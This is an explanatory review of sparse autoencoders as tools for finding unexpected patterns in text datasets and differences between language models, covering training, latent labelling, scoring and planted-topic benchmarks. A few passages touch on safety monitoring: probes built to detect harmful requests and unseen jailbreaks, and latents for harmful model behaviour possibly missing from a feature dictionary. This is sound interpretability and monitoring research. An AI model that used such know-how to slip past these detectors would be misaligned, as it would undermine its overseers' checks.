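# Testing whether sparse autoencoders discover unexpected patterns in datasets and differences between models

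## How sparse features become hypotheses

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes a list of numbers produced by another network and rebuilds it from a large set of components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers first trained SAEs on the internal activity of language models to find out which concepts those models represent. More recently, some have used SAEs to find patterns in text that nobody specified in advance, such as what separates the headlines people click from the ones they skip, how two collections of documents differ, or what changed in a model's answers after extra training.

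Such a search produces a hypothesis, which here means a natural-language statement that some property predicts an outcome, or is more common in one dataset or model than in another. An example is "Headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks." *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs this way, distinguishes these discovery tasks, where the method outputs the concept, from known-concept tasks, where somebody names the concept beforehand. SAEs have a contested record on known-concept tasks.

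### Activations, embeddings and neurons

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes at every layer. An embedding is a single list of numbers for a whole text, such as a headline or a restaurant review. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for instance, outputs 1,536 numbers per text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, which makes embeddings good for search and prediction, but it is hard to tell what any individual number represents.

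The obvious guess is that each position in the list, each "neuron", stands for one thing. Often it doesn't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the picture of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out in very small networks. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model with $d$ dimensions encodes $m$ features, with $m \gg d$. (A feature here is a pattern in the input, like "is about hurricanes".)

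A network can represent three features in two dimensions by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, a measurement along its direction gives 1, and a measurement along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can cut off at zero. When two features are active together, each measures only 0.5, so the measurements are less clear. The scheme therefore works as long as features rarely coincide, and most features are rare. Few sentences, for example, are about both hurricanes and tax law. If the first feature lies along the plane's horizontal axis, that axis picks up something from all three features and the vertical axis from two. The axes correspond to neurons, so someone who looks only at individual neurons sees a mixture of features.

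It is not settled how far this carries over to real models. *Toy Models of Superposition* expresses much less confidence in its geometric results than in the existence of polysemantic neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the blocks that process each token on its own) are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. Neurons can be hard to name, but we can't assume that they always are.

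### The autoencoder

An SAE looks for the feature directions instead of accepting the axes. It has two halves. The encoder turns a list $e$ of $D$ numbers into a code $z$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat e$ of the original list. In the form that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use:

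$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(e - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}))$$

$$\hat e = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The $W$s are tables of weights and the $b$s are offsets, all of which training adjusts. Each of the $M$ entries of $z$ is a latent. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU then zeroes anything negative. With five latents and $k=2$, scores of 0.2, 3.1, −0.4, 1.7 and 0.9 become 0, 3.1, 0, 1.7 and 0. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt list:

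$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e - \hat e \rVert_2^2$$

The TopK rule, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations, comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Many SAEs instead add an L1 penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) argues against this penalty because it shrinks every activation toward zero, even those of latents that should be active, and because the number of active latents has to be tuned by trial and error, whereas TopK sets it directly. However, some latents never reach the top $k$, so they get no training signal and stay dead. Movva and colleagues add an auxiliary loss term that trains dead latents to fit the error left by the active ones.

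Experiments show that many latents respond to things people can name, even though the loss has no term that rewards this. The intuition is that any given text expresses only a small fraction of all concepts, so the entries of a code with few active entries could plausibly line up with concepts.

The number of latents, $M$, and the number active per input, $k$, determine how fine-grained the concepts are. Movva and colleagues illustrate this with restaurant reviews. An SAE with 16 latents, 4 of them active per review, might have a single latent for mentions of price. With 32 latents, it might have separate ones for high and low prices. If 8 can be active per review, niche properties such as the number of exclamation marks might get their own latents. If either $M$ or $k$ is too large, some latents become redundant or uninterpretable.

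A latent also has a direction, which is its column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. When the SAE is trained on a language model's activations, researchers can steer the model by adding that direction to the activations or subtracting it as the model writes, then observe how the behaviour changes. In the best-known case, recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, Anthropic set a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude to an artificially high level. Some features steer better than others, and a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer well. Steering gives causal evidence about a model, but a hypothesis about a set of documents needs only a reliable way to tell which documents have the property.

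### Naming a latent

An SAE can have millions of latents, identified only by number, so researchers use a language model to name them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built the pipeline that much later work copies. They run an SAE over ten million tokens of text and record where each latent fires. They then show a language model 40 short excerpts that activate the latent, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a description, which becomes the latent's label. They estimate that labeling costs about $200 per million latents.

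A label is a guess about what the latent responds to, and it can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind most of that work, gives the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad. It covers every text that activates the latent, so its recall is high, but it also covers many texts that don't, so its precision is low. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow. Its precision is high, but its recall is low because it leaves out "won't". The choice of examples affects how broad the label is. Excerpts taken only from the strongest activations give narrow labels, while in experiments by Paulo and colleagues, excerpts sampled evenly across the whole range of activation strengths sometimes gave labels too vague to mean anything.

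Researchers score a label by treating it as a classifier. In Paulo and colleagues' detection test, a language model gets the label and a mix of texts, and picks out the texts that activate the latent. Fuzzing tests the label on individual tokens by giving the model excerpts with some tokens marked and having it identify those in which the marks fall on the activating tokens. In the older simulation method, the model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

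All of these methods rely on correlations with the input, which fails for some latents. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. For such latents, they instead score how an intervention changes the model's output.

Movva and colleagues use a close relative of detection, which they call fidelity. They show GPT-4o ten texts that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask for a concept present in the strong group and absent from the weak one. They do this three times per latent. A cheaper model then checks 100 strong and 100 weak texts for each proposed concept, and the best F1 score wins. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose the checker finds the concept in 90 of the strong texts and 30 of the weak ones. Recall is 90/100, precision is 90/120,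 and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.82$$

The choice of label for a latent matters a good deal. On Yelp reviews, Movva and colleagues wrote ten candidate labels for each of twenty latents and compared the best set with the worst. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best labels and 0.53 for the worst. On held-out reviews, which were used only to test the hypotheses, the best labels accounted for 76 percent of the variation in star ratings and the worst for 61 percent. For one latent, the best label, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", predicted ratings, while the worst, about the management's attempts to deal with a complaint, did not.

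In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random sample of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label, and found that together these choices affected fidelity scores more than the type of SAE did. Detection was the most reliable scoring method, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. Even with detection, the ten best-scoring latents did not reliably overlap between random samples of the same corpus. Fidelity is therefore a sensible way to choose between two labels for one latent within one experiment, but a reader can conclude very little from a fidelity of 0.8 in one paper and 0.7 in another.

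### From embeddings to predictors

HypotheSAEs, a method from Movva and colleagues, combines these pieces in three steps. It generates features, selects some of them, and labels the selected ones. It starts from texts that each come with an outcome, such as a star rating or a speaker's political party.

HypotheSAEs first computes an embedding for every text and trains an SAE on the embeddings, without yet using the outcome. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already trained SAEs on embeddings of the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics and 153,000 computer-science papers. The SAEs in HypotheSAEs are small because each only has to cover one domain. They have 1,024 latents for the Yelp reviews and 4,096 for speeches in the US Congress.

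It enters in the second step. Let $Z$ be the table with one row per text and one column per latent, and $\mathbf{y}$ the outcomes. The method fits a regression with an L1 penalty, this time on the coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\lVert \mathbf{y} - Z\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

The penalty drives most coefficients to exactly zero. A search over $\lambda$ finds the value at which the number of nonzero coefficients equals the number of hypotheses the researcher wants, which is twenty in the main experiments. For a yes-or-no outcome, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. The third step labels the latents with nonzero coefficients, and each label becomes a hypothesis about what predicts the outcome. The second step could use any statistical selection method, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*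 (2026) makes the selection account for other variables that the researcher names.

Why should a predictive latent yield a predictive sentence? Movva and colleagues prove an inequality that answers this. Scale the outcome $Y$ to lie between 0 and 1, and let $S$ be the gap in its average between texts with and without something:

$$S(Z) = \big|\,E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

Here $Z$ marks whether the latent fires, and $\hat Z$ marks whether the text has the property in the label. Then

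$$S(\hat Z) \geq S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall},\,\text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat Z=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

The label's predictive gap is at most $\delta$ smaller than the latent's. Suppose a latent has a gap of 0.30 and fires in 5 percent of texts, and its label applies equally often. If precision and recall are both 0.90, the label's gap is at least 0.19. If the lower of the two is 0.75, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.04.

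The inequality guarantees little about the effects people care about. Of the fifteen significant hypotheses that Movva and colleagues report for headlines, fourteen have a gap below 0.2. If a fidelity of about 0.79, like that in the Yelp experiment, held across a whole dataset, the inequality would guarantee nothing about an effect that small. It explains why the procedure makes sense, but the evidence for any given hypothesis has to come from held-out data.

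### From a reader model to differences

When the data include no outcome, researchers can still look for differences between two sets of text, which is called dataset diffing. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this with an existing SAE. They run every document through a reader model, a language model used only to annotate text, whether a person or a model wrote it. Their reader model is Llama 3.3 70B, and the SAE, from the interpretability company Goodfire, has 65,536 latents, 61,521 of which have labels.

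The reader model gives every latent an activation at every token, and a document needs a single value, so Jiang and colleagues take the maximum over tokens:

$$v_i(d) = \max_{t \in d} a_i(t)$$

They then reduce $v_i$ to present or absent. A latent counts as present if it is active on more than one token, according to their main text, or at least one, according to their appendix. The frequency of a latent in a dataset is the share of documents where it is present, and they rank latents by how much more frequent they are in the target dataset than in the other. With several comparison datasets, they compare a latent's frequency in the target with its highest frequency among the others.

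Jiang and colleagues take up to 200 latents with the largest differences and write new labels for them from ten activating and ten non-activating documents. A language model then merges the labels into at most ten hypotheses. Each hypothesis no longer corresponds to a single latent, and it may be wrong. An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a text has a stated property, therefore checks every document against each hypothesis. Jiang and colleagues count a difference as valid if the frequencies the judge finds differ by more than one percentage point.

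Nearly all methods in this field, including HypotheSAEs, use LLM judges to check hypotheses against texts, and this is the expensive step. Checking twenty hypotheses against 10,000 reviews takes 200,000 separate decisions, whereas one pass through an SAE gives every latent for a text. Much of the appeal of SAEs here is that they reduce the number of hypotheses the judge has to check. The judge's prompt can also bias the results. The one Jiang and colleagues use tells the judge to answer no when unsure, which will tend to lower the counts for vague properties.

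The two versions differ in where their candidate hypotheses come from. HypotheSAEs trains its SAE on the dataset being studied, so a small dataset limits what the SAE can learn. With a reader model, the candidates exist before anyone looks at the data, and the remaining steps select and test them. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) points out that the SAE's original training on an outside corpus can count as the hypothesis generation.

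Dataset diffing is also a simple way to compare models, such as a base model and a version fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrower set of examples. Researchers give both models the same prompts and diff their answers as two datasets. Jiang and colleagues do this with Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-Next, whose language component is a fine-tuned version of Vicuna-7B. The reader model processes only the answers, not either model's internal activations. Other methods do use those activations, including crosscoders, which are SAE variants that learn one shared set of latents for two models.

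### A toy comparison

Suppose models A and B each answer the same five prompts, two of which are about cooking, and the reader model's SAE has just three latents. In A's first answer the latent labelled "asks for more context" has activations 0, 0, 2.1, 0.4 and 0 on successive tokens. The maximum is 2.1. Doing this for every latent and every answer gives:

| Answer | Asks for more context | Mentions cooking | Apologises |
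|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| A3 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.1 |
| A5 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| B2 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| B3 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.2 |
| B4 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| **Frequency in A** | 4/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| **Frequency in B** | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| **Difference (A − B)** | +0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |

A feature counts as present in a response if its activation is above zero. Both models were given the same prompts so that topics such as cooking would drop out of the comparison. The top hypothesis is that model A asks for additional context more often than model B.

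The judge then checks all ten answers. It confirms A1, A3, A5 and B3 but rejects A4, because the closing line "let me know how it goes" isn't a request for anything. A4's weak activation of 0.3 had counted as much as the activation of 2.6. The verified difference is 3/5 − 1/5 = +0.4, which is smaller than before but still positive.

The gap may be due to chance. With samples this small, a latent that fires at random on half of all answers would show a gap of +0.6 or more about one time in eighteen, and a dictionary of 61,521 labelled latents gives many opportunities for this to happen. Jiang and colleagues reduce the risk by using a thousand or more prompts. But their judge checks the same answers that produced the hypotheses, so it can catch bad labels but not differences that arose by chance in the sample. HypotheSAEs guards against both problems by testing on held-out texts.

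### What a score has to settle

A language model can produce many plausible hypotheses with or without an SAE, so scoring them matters most. The most basic criterion is whether a hypothesis is true, which takes some care to check. A label may describe its latent accurately even though the property it names predicts nothing in new data. A hypothesis that holds in new data can still mislead about causes. For example, headlines that mention shock may differ from competing headlines in many other ways.

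Whether a hypothesis is new depends on what people already knew. In one check, Movva and colleagues put earlier published findings into the same regression and see whether the new hypotheses still add anything. This tests only statistical novelty, and a specialist might already know a pattern that passes.

A hypothesis can be true and predictive without being useful. HypoGeniC, a rival method that asks a language model to propose hypotheses directly from examples, proposed that a low-rated Yelp review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". This is true and predicts ratings better than almost any other hypothesis on the list, but it only restates what a low rating is. A restaurant owner would learn more from a hypothesis about refunds, even if it predicted ratings less well.

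Missed patterns are the hardest thing to score, because a list of hypotheses doesn't show what it left out. An SAE can't reveal a pattern that it has no latent for. About 4,000 latents in Jiang and colleagues' dictionary lack labels, and they suspect this is because Goodfire removed many of the harmful features. If so, the method could miss some of the bad behaviour that researchers want to find in models. To measure misses, researchers need an independent list of the patterns that were there to find, and the most direct way to get one is to plant the patterns.

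## The argument that known-concept tests miss discovery

By early 2025 researchers had tested SAEs against long lists of concepts, and simpler methods had usually done better. *Position*, which first appeared that June and came out in revised form at a machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that these results are a poor guide to discovery. The argument goes like this:

1. SAEs have lost to simpler methods at detecting a named concept in text, at steering a model toward one, and at making a model unlearn one. In these tasks the concept is an input.
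2. SAEs have done well at finding what predicts an outcome, and at explaining how a language model arrives at an answer. In these tasks the concept is an output.
3. The losses have ordinary causes. An SAE's code holds less information than the activations it comes from, which hurts detection. Prompting steers well because developers train language models to follow instructions.
4. The simpler methods are badly equipped to produce a list of candidate concepts. An SAE produces one, and researchers can then check each candidate against the data.
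5. So the losses are no reason to avoid SAEs for discovery.

Here, a concept is "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

This argument depends heavily on checking hypotheses after they are proposed. Suppose a latent for surprise fires on only half of the headlines that express surprise. It is a poor detector, but it may still be good enough to suggest the hypothesis, which an LLM judge can then test by reading every headline, without using the latent. In discovery, an unreliable latent does lasting harm only if it causes a good hypothesis to be missed.

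### The negative results

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each task they trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. The SAE probes used up to 128 latents, the ones whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines, such as logistic regression, used the raw activations.

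Kantamneni and colleagues tested what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes as an extra option. For each task, the practitioner picks whichever method scores best on validation data, and only that method's score on separate test data counts. Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score would overstate the benefit of SAEs. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful average gain when data were scarce, imbalanced or badly labelled, which is where they might be expected to help most.

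Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder latents often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One task was to spot the phrase "living room". Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random sentence with the phrase above a random sentence without it. A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

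How well SAE probes compared depended heavily on the quality of the baselines. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all the tokens, as Jiang and colleagues do in dataset diffing, raised that to 19.6 percent. Kantamneni and colleagues then let the baselines combine tokens too, and the figure fell to 8.7 percent. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post by the paper's two lead authors, describes the results as substantially more negative than those they had posted months earlier.

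Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts. They took the concepts from the labels of the SAEs' own latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing them, so each concept supposedly had a latent. For detection, one of the best methods was also one of the simplest. It subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it,

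$$w = \bar e_{+} - \bar e_{-}$$

and scores a new text by how far its activation points along $w$. This reached an AUC of 0.942, against 0.695 for the latent that carried the concept's label. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent, the SAE reached 0.917.

Most of the gap therefore came from choosing latents by their labels, which Wu and colleagues also partly blame. This is a problem for the known/unknown distinction, because labels are what discovery produces. Checking the labels will rule out those that predict nothing, but it won't recover the concepts that better labels would have named.

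For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Prompting averaged 0.894 and SAEs 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, closed much of that gap. They matched latents to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches on each forum, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several forums the SAE then did about as well as AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, though prompting stayed ahead. Since they kept only the best matches, their result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE has a good latent for whatever concept a user asks for.

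Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results in a March 2025 post. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, including requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the probes on different datasets and on jailbreaks the probes had not seen. A probe that used a few latents generalised worse than an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations, which was nearly perfect on the new data. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe that used a few meaningful latents would ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

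The team decided to give SAE research lower priority, citing its own work and that of Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. The post says this is not a commitment to give up on SAEs. Neel Nanda, the team's senior author, answered "Basically" when asked in the fireside chat *White-box Methods for AI Control* whether they had given up.

### What the loss of information explains

An SAE computes its code $z$ from the activation $e$ and nothing else. Two texts with different activations may get the same code, and then no probe that sees only the code can tell them apart. In general, for any concept $C$,

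$$I(C; z) \leq I(C; e)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The same holds for the reconstruction $\hat e$. *Position* makes the slightly stronger claim that a reconstruction holds strictly less information than the original. That is nearly always true in practice, since reconstructions have errors, although what goes missing may have nothing to do with the concept.

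This argument does not fully explain the negative results. The inequality limits the best possible classifier, one with unlimited data, whereas real probes learn from a limited number of examples. With only twenty examples, a probe might learn a concept more easily from a single SAE latent devoted to it than from thousands of tangled activation values. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this possibility, which the inequality does not rule out. The DeepMind team also trained probes on SAE reconstructions and found them only slightly worse than probes on the original activations. Lost information explains part of the gap, but probably only a small part.

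The inequality also applies to discovery, since a concept lost in encoding can't become a hypothesis. The case for discovery therefore depends on whether an SAE, despite its gaps, can produce a better list of hypotheses than the alternatives.

The known-concept column in *Position* includes large head-to-head comparisons of methods, but only one of the two main examples in the discovery column does. That example is HypotheSAEs, which made its comparison on held-out data. The other is Anthropic's work on how a language model produces its answers, which used close relatives of SAEs. After the model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", researchers found an active feature for "rabbit", the rhyme it went on to use. Interventions confirmed that the model had planned ahead. The finding is striking, but *Position* doesn't report anyone trying and failing to make it with a simpler method.

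### Discovery with simple baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs on tasks that closely resemble discovery. One task was to distinguish texts written by people from texts written by ChatGPT. A single latent separated them with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This led the researchers to check how the texts ended. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, an accident of how the dataset was assembled.

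They then asked whether they had needed the SAE. They ran the ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw.

The other case was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that carry labels for whether they are grammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences it fired on despite a "grammatical" label really were ungrammatical. Logistic regression turned up bad labels of the same kind. To see how common they were, Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote went against the official label 25 percent of the time. (An earlier check with native speakers had found 13 percent.)

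On the sentences where the vote and the label differed, the single latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. The two classifiers were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse than logistic regression where the labels were right. A plausible reason for both results is that a classifier built on one latent has little capacity to learn any pattern, including the annotators' mistakes.

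These cases count against the claim that simple baselines can only act on known concepts. Researchers can find something nobody specified by looking at the examples a probe scores highest. But the cases are weak evidence that baselines alone would have led to the discoveries, because in both the researchers first found the problem with an SAE and then went back to the baseline knowing what to look for. A fair comparison would give each method to people who hadn't seen the answer. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that a probe yields one direction, and so one coarse pattern, while an SAE can separate several patterns.

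Smith and colleagues at DeepMind had a similar experience. They took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. Only the harmless set contained questions, so one of the latents that best separated the two sets responded to question marks. They cleaned the data before their main comparison, which helped the linear probe, the method that performed best. They write that they might never have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, without reading through the data, but they also think simpler methods could plausibly have found it given more time.

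### Language models can list concepts too

The baselines in the known-concept tests were mostly classifiers and steering methods. A classifier for basketball players can't list the concepts that predict clicks, but a language model can, and HypoGeniC relies on that ability.

Concept bottleneck models predict an outcome from a fixed set of named concepts, and *Position* notes that in recent versions a language model proposes the set. *Position* counts these concepts as known because an expert or a language model must supply them beforehand. This is odd, because it defines a concept as unknown when the researcher can't specify it, and a researcher who asks a language model for suggestions can't specify the concepts.

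Without the claim that only SAEs can enumerate, the argument is about whether SAEs or language models produce the better list. The SAE's list may be better because a language model can read only so many examples at once and may fall back on what people usually say about headlines, while an SAE processes the whole dataset and learns latents for patterns that recur in it. However, prompting a language model requires neither an SAE nor access to a model's activations. HypotheSAEs did beat prompting on held-out outcomes, but deciding which list is better takes experiments and can't be done by sorting tasks into known and unknown.

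### How strong a claim is "unknown unknowns"?

The DeepMind results set off an argument about what probing shows. One of the DeepMind authors wrote that the early hopes for SAEs had been very ambitious. People hoped SAEs would find "unknown unknowns" (things nobody thought to look for), represent them crisply, and ideally break a model's activity down completely into concepts. The author wrote that finding unknown unknowns was still promising but was a weaker claim by itself, and that the team had tested the other claims.

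Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed that it had. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, he would not expect a probe restricted to a few of those concepts to generalise much better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is a question about classification more than about SAEs.

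DeepMind replied that the size of the gap mattered. Slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept, or that "harmful intent" was not a single concept in the model. DeepMind added that its update was based on several failed applications together, and that the few successes were either contrived or "just in the domain of discovery".

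That last phrase concedes the main point of *Position* but gives it little weight. Another comment from DeepMind's side is more damaging to the case for discovery. According to that comment, SAEs are like clustering algorithms, a neat way to make partial sense of data, and it is still unclear whether they generate hypotheses better than methods that need only a model's outputs and don't require training an SAE first.

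Marks was happy to treat SAEs as fancy clustering. But he put only about 35 percent of the expected value of interpretability in finding unanticipated problems. He expected more from cases where people can name the concept but have no data that isolates it. In one such case, a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies had picked up on gender. Marks and his co-authors removed the gender cue by switching off the latents that seemed to represent it, without any examples labelled by gender. (Somebody later found that deleting gendered words from the text works well too, so the case was easier than it had looked.)

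Cases like this don't fit the known/unknown distinction very well. The concept is given in advance, which should favour the baselines, but a supervised probe needs labelled examples and here there are none. SAEs may be at a disadvantage in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues as much because labels are available as because the concept has been named.

*Position* itself has moved in this direction. Its 2025 title was "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts". In 2026 the title became "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns", and the advice against known-concept uses was removed.

 

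*Position* now says that SAEs are especially powerful for unknown concepts "even if" they may be less effective for known ones. It cites increasingly positive results on known concepts and does not rule out more. This claim fits the evidence better, including Jørgensen and Hansen's steering results. It is also harder to refute, because success on either kind of task is compatible with it.

### Benchmarks with an answer key

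Even if known-concept tests are the wrong tests, replacing them is difficult because a benchmark needs an answer key to score a method automatically. The method doesn't see the key, but the benchmark's makers already know every concept in it, whereas in a real discovery nobody has a key.

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which applies SAEs to images, similarly distinguishes confirming known concepts from open-ended discovery. It tests the first with a standard benchmark of labelled concepts and the second with a case study in ecology. The benchmark can show that an SAE recovers concepts without being given their labels, but it is an extrapolation to conclude that the SAE will also recover concepts no one has labelled.

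That extrapolation calls for caution because the makers of a benchmark can only include concepts they were able to think of and put into words. An SAE is likely to have latents for these concepts, and a language model is likely to be able to label them and to propose them without an SAE. The benchmark could therefore make every method look better than it would be on real unknowns, and hide any advantage SAEs have on patterns that are hard to guess.

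Answer keys are also incomplete and sometimes wrong. The grammar latent had an AUC of only 0.76 against CoLA's official labels, but this score penalized the latent wherever it was right and the label was wrong. The researchers discovered the bad labels by reading the sentences.

Suppose a benchmark's makers plant five patterns in a dataset, and a method returns ten hypotheses, four of which match different planted patterns. Scored against the planted patterns, the method found 80 percent of them, and 40 percent of its hypotheses were right. But real text also has plenty of patterns that nobody planted. If three of the other six hypotheses describe such patterns, 70 percent were right, and the method's only discoveries are among the six scored as mistakes. Testing those six on held-out data would show which ones hold up, but not how many other unplanted patterns the method missed, so the 80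 percent applies only to patterns that were already known.

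## Recovering patterns planted in datasets

Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on texts that people had already sorted into topics. They chose a few topics and labeled each text 1 if it belonged to one of them and 0 otherwise. They gave HypotheSAEs the texts and labels but not the topics. The method succeeds if its hypotheses name the chosen topics.

The Wiki dataset has 11,979 Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's editors file each article under three nested categories, such as Media and Drama, then Television, then The Simpsons Episodes. Movva and colleagues use the narrowest level, which has 69 subcategories after they drop those with fewer than 100 articles. In Wiki-5 the planted topics are the five largest subcategories, which hold 15 percent of the articles. In Wiki-15 they are the fifteen largest, which hold 35 percent. The Bills dataset has about 21,000 bills from the US Congress between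 2007 and 2017, sorted into 70 topics such as "Macroeconomics: Tax Code". As in Wiki-5, the five largest topics are planted, and they hold 24 percent of the bills.

For each dataset, 2,000 texts are used to choose the SAE's settings and another 2,000 to score the hypotheses. The task is easier than a real search in two ways. Each method is given the number of topics, because it has to return exactly that many hypotheses. The outcome also has no noise. Every article about a Simpsons episode gets a 1, whereas in a real search, a headline that mentions shock only sometimes gets more clicks.

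### Pairing hypotheses with topics

Hypotheses come back in no particular order, so the scorer has to decide which one to compare with which topic. GPT-4o-mini first reads the held-out texts and marks which of them have the property in each hypothesis. With $H$ hypotheses and $H$ topics, this gives an $H \times H$ table of correlations between the marks and true membership of the topics. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total:

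$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \mathrm{corr}\big(r_i,\ \hat h_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Here $r_i$ records which texts belong to topic $i$, and $\hat h_j$ records which texts the judge marked for hypothesis $j$.

Suppose 1,000 held-out articles include 60 on Atlantic storms, 40 on Pacific storms and 50 on Simpsons episodes, and these are the three planted topics. A method proposes "is about a tropical storm", "is about a storm that hit the United States" and "is about a television comedy". The judge marks all 100 storm articles for the first hypothesis. For the second it marks 30 Atlantic storms and 2 Pacific ones, and for the third it marks the 50 Simpsons episodes and 30 other articles. The correlations are:

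| Planted topic | Tropical storm | Storm that hit the US | Television comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic storms | 0.76 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Pacific storms | 0.61 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Simpsons episodes | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.78 |

If the scorer matched Atlantic storms with their best hypothesis, "tropical storm", the hypothesis left for Pacific storms would have almost nothing to do with them. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds a pairing that scores slightly lower for Atlantic storms (0.67 instead of 0.76) but much higher for Pacific storms (0.61 instead of 0.02).

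F1 then measures how well each hypothesis picks out the articles in its topic. The hypothesis about storms that hit the United States is right about 30 of the 32 articles it covers, but it finds only 30 of the 60 Atlantic storms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 30}{60 + 32} \approx 0.65$$

"Tropical storm" matches all 40 Pacific storms and 60 other articles, which gives an F1 of 0.57. "Television comedy" gets 0.77, and the method's score is the mean of the three F1s, 0.66.

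Surface similarity compares the wording instead. GPT-4o rates whether the hypothesis and the topic's name mean the same thing (1), are related (0.5) or are distinct (0). Each pair's score is the average of five ratings. If Pacific storms were rated "same" twice and "related" three times, that pair would score 0.7. If the other two pairs each scored 0.5, the method's average would be 0.57.

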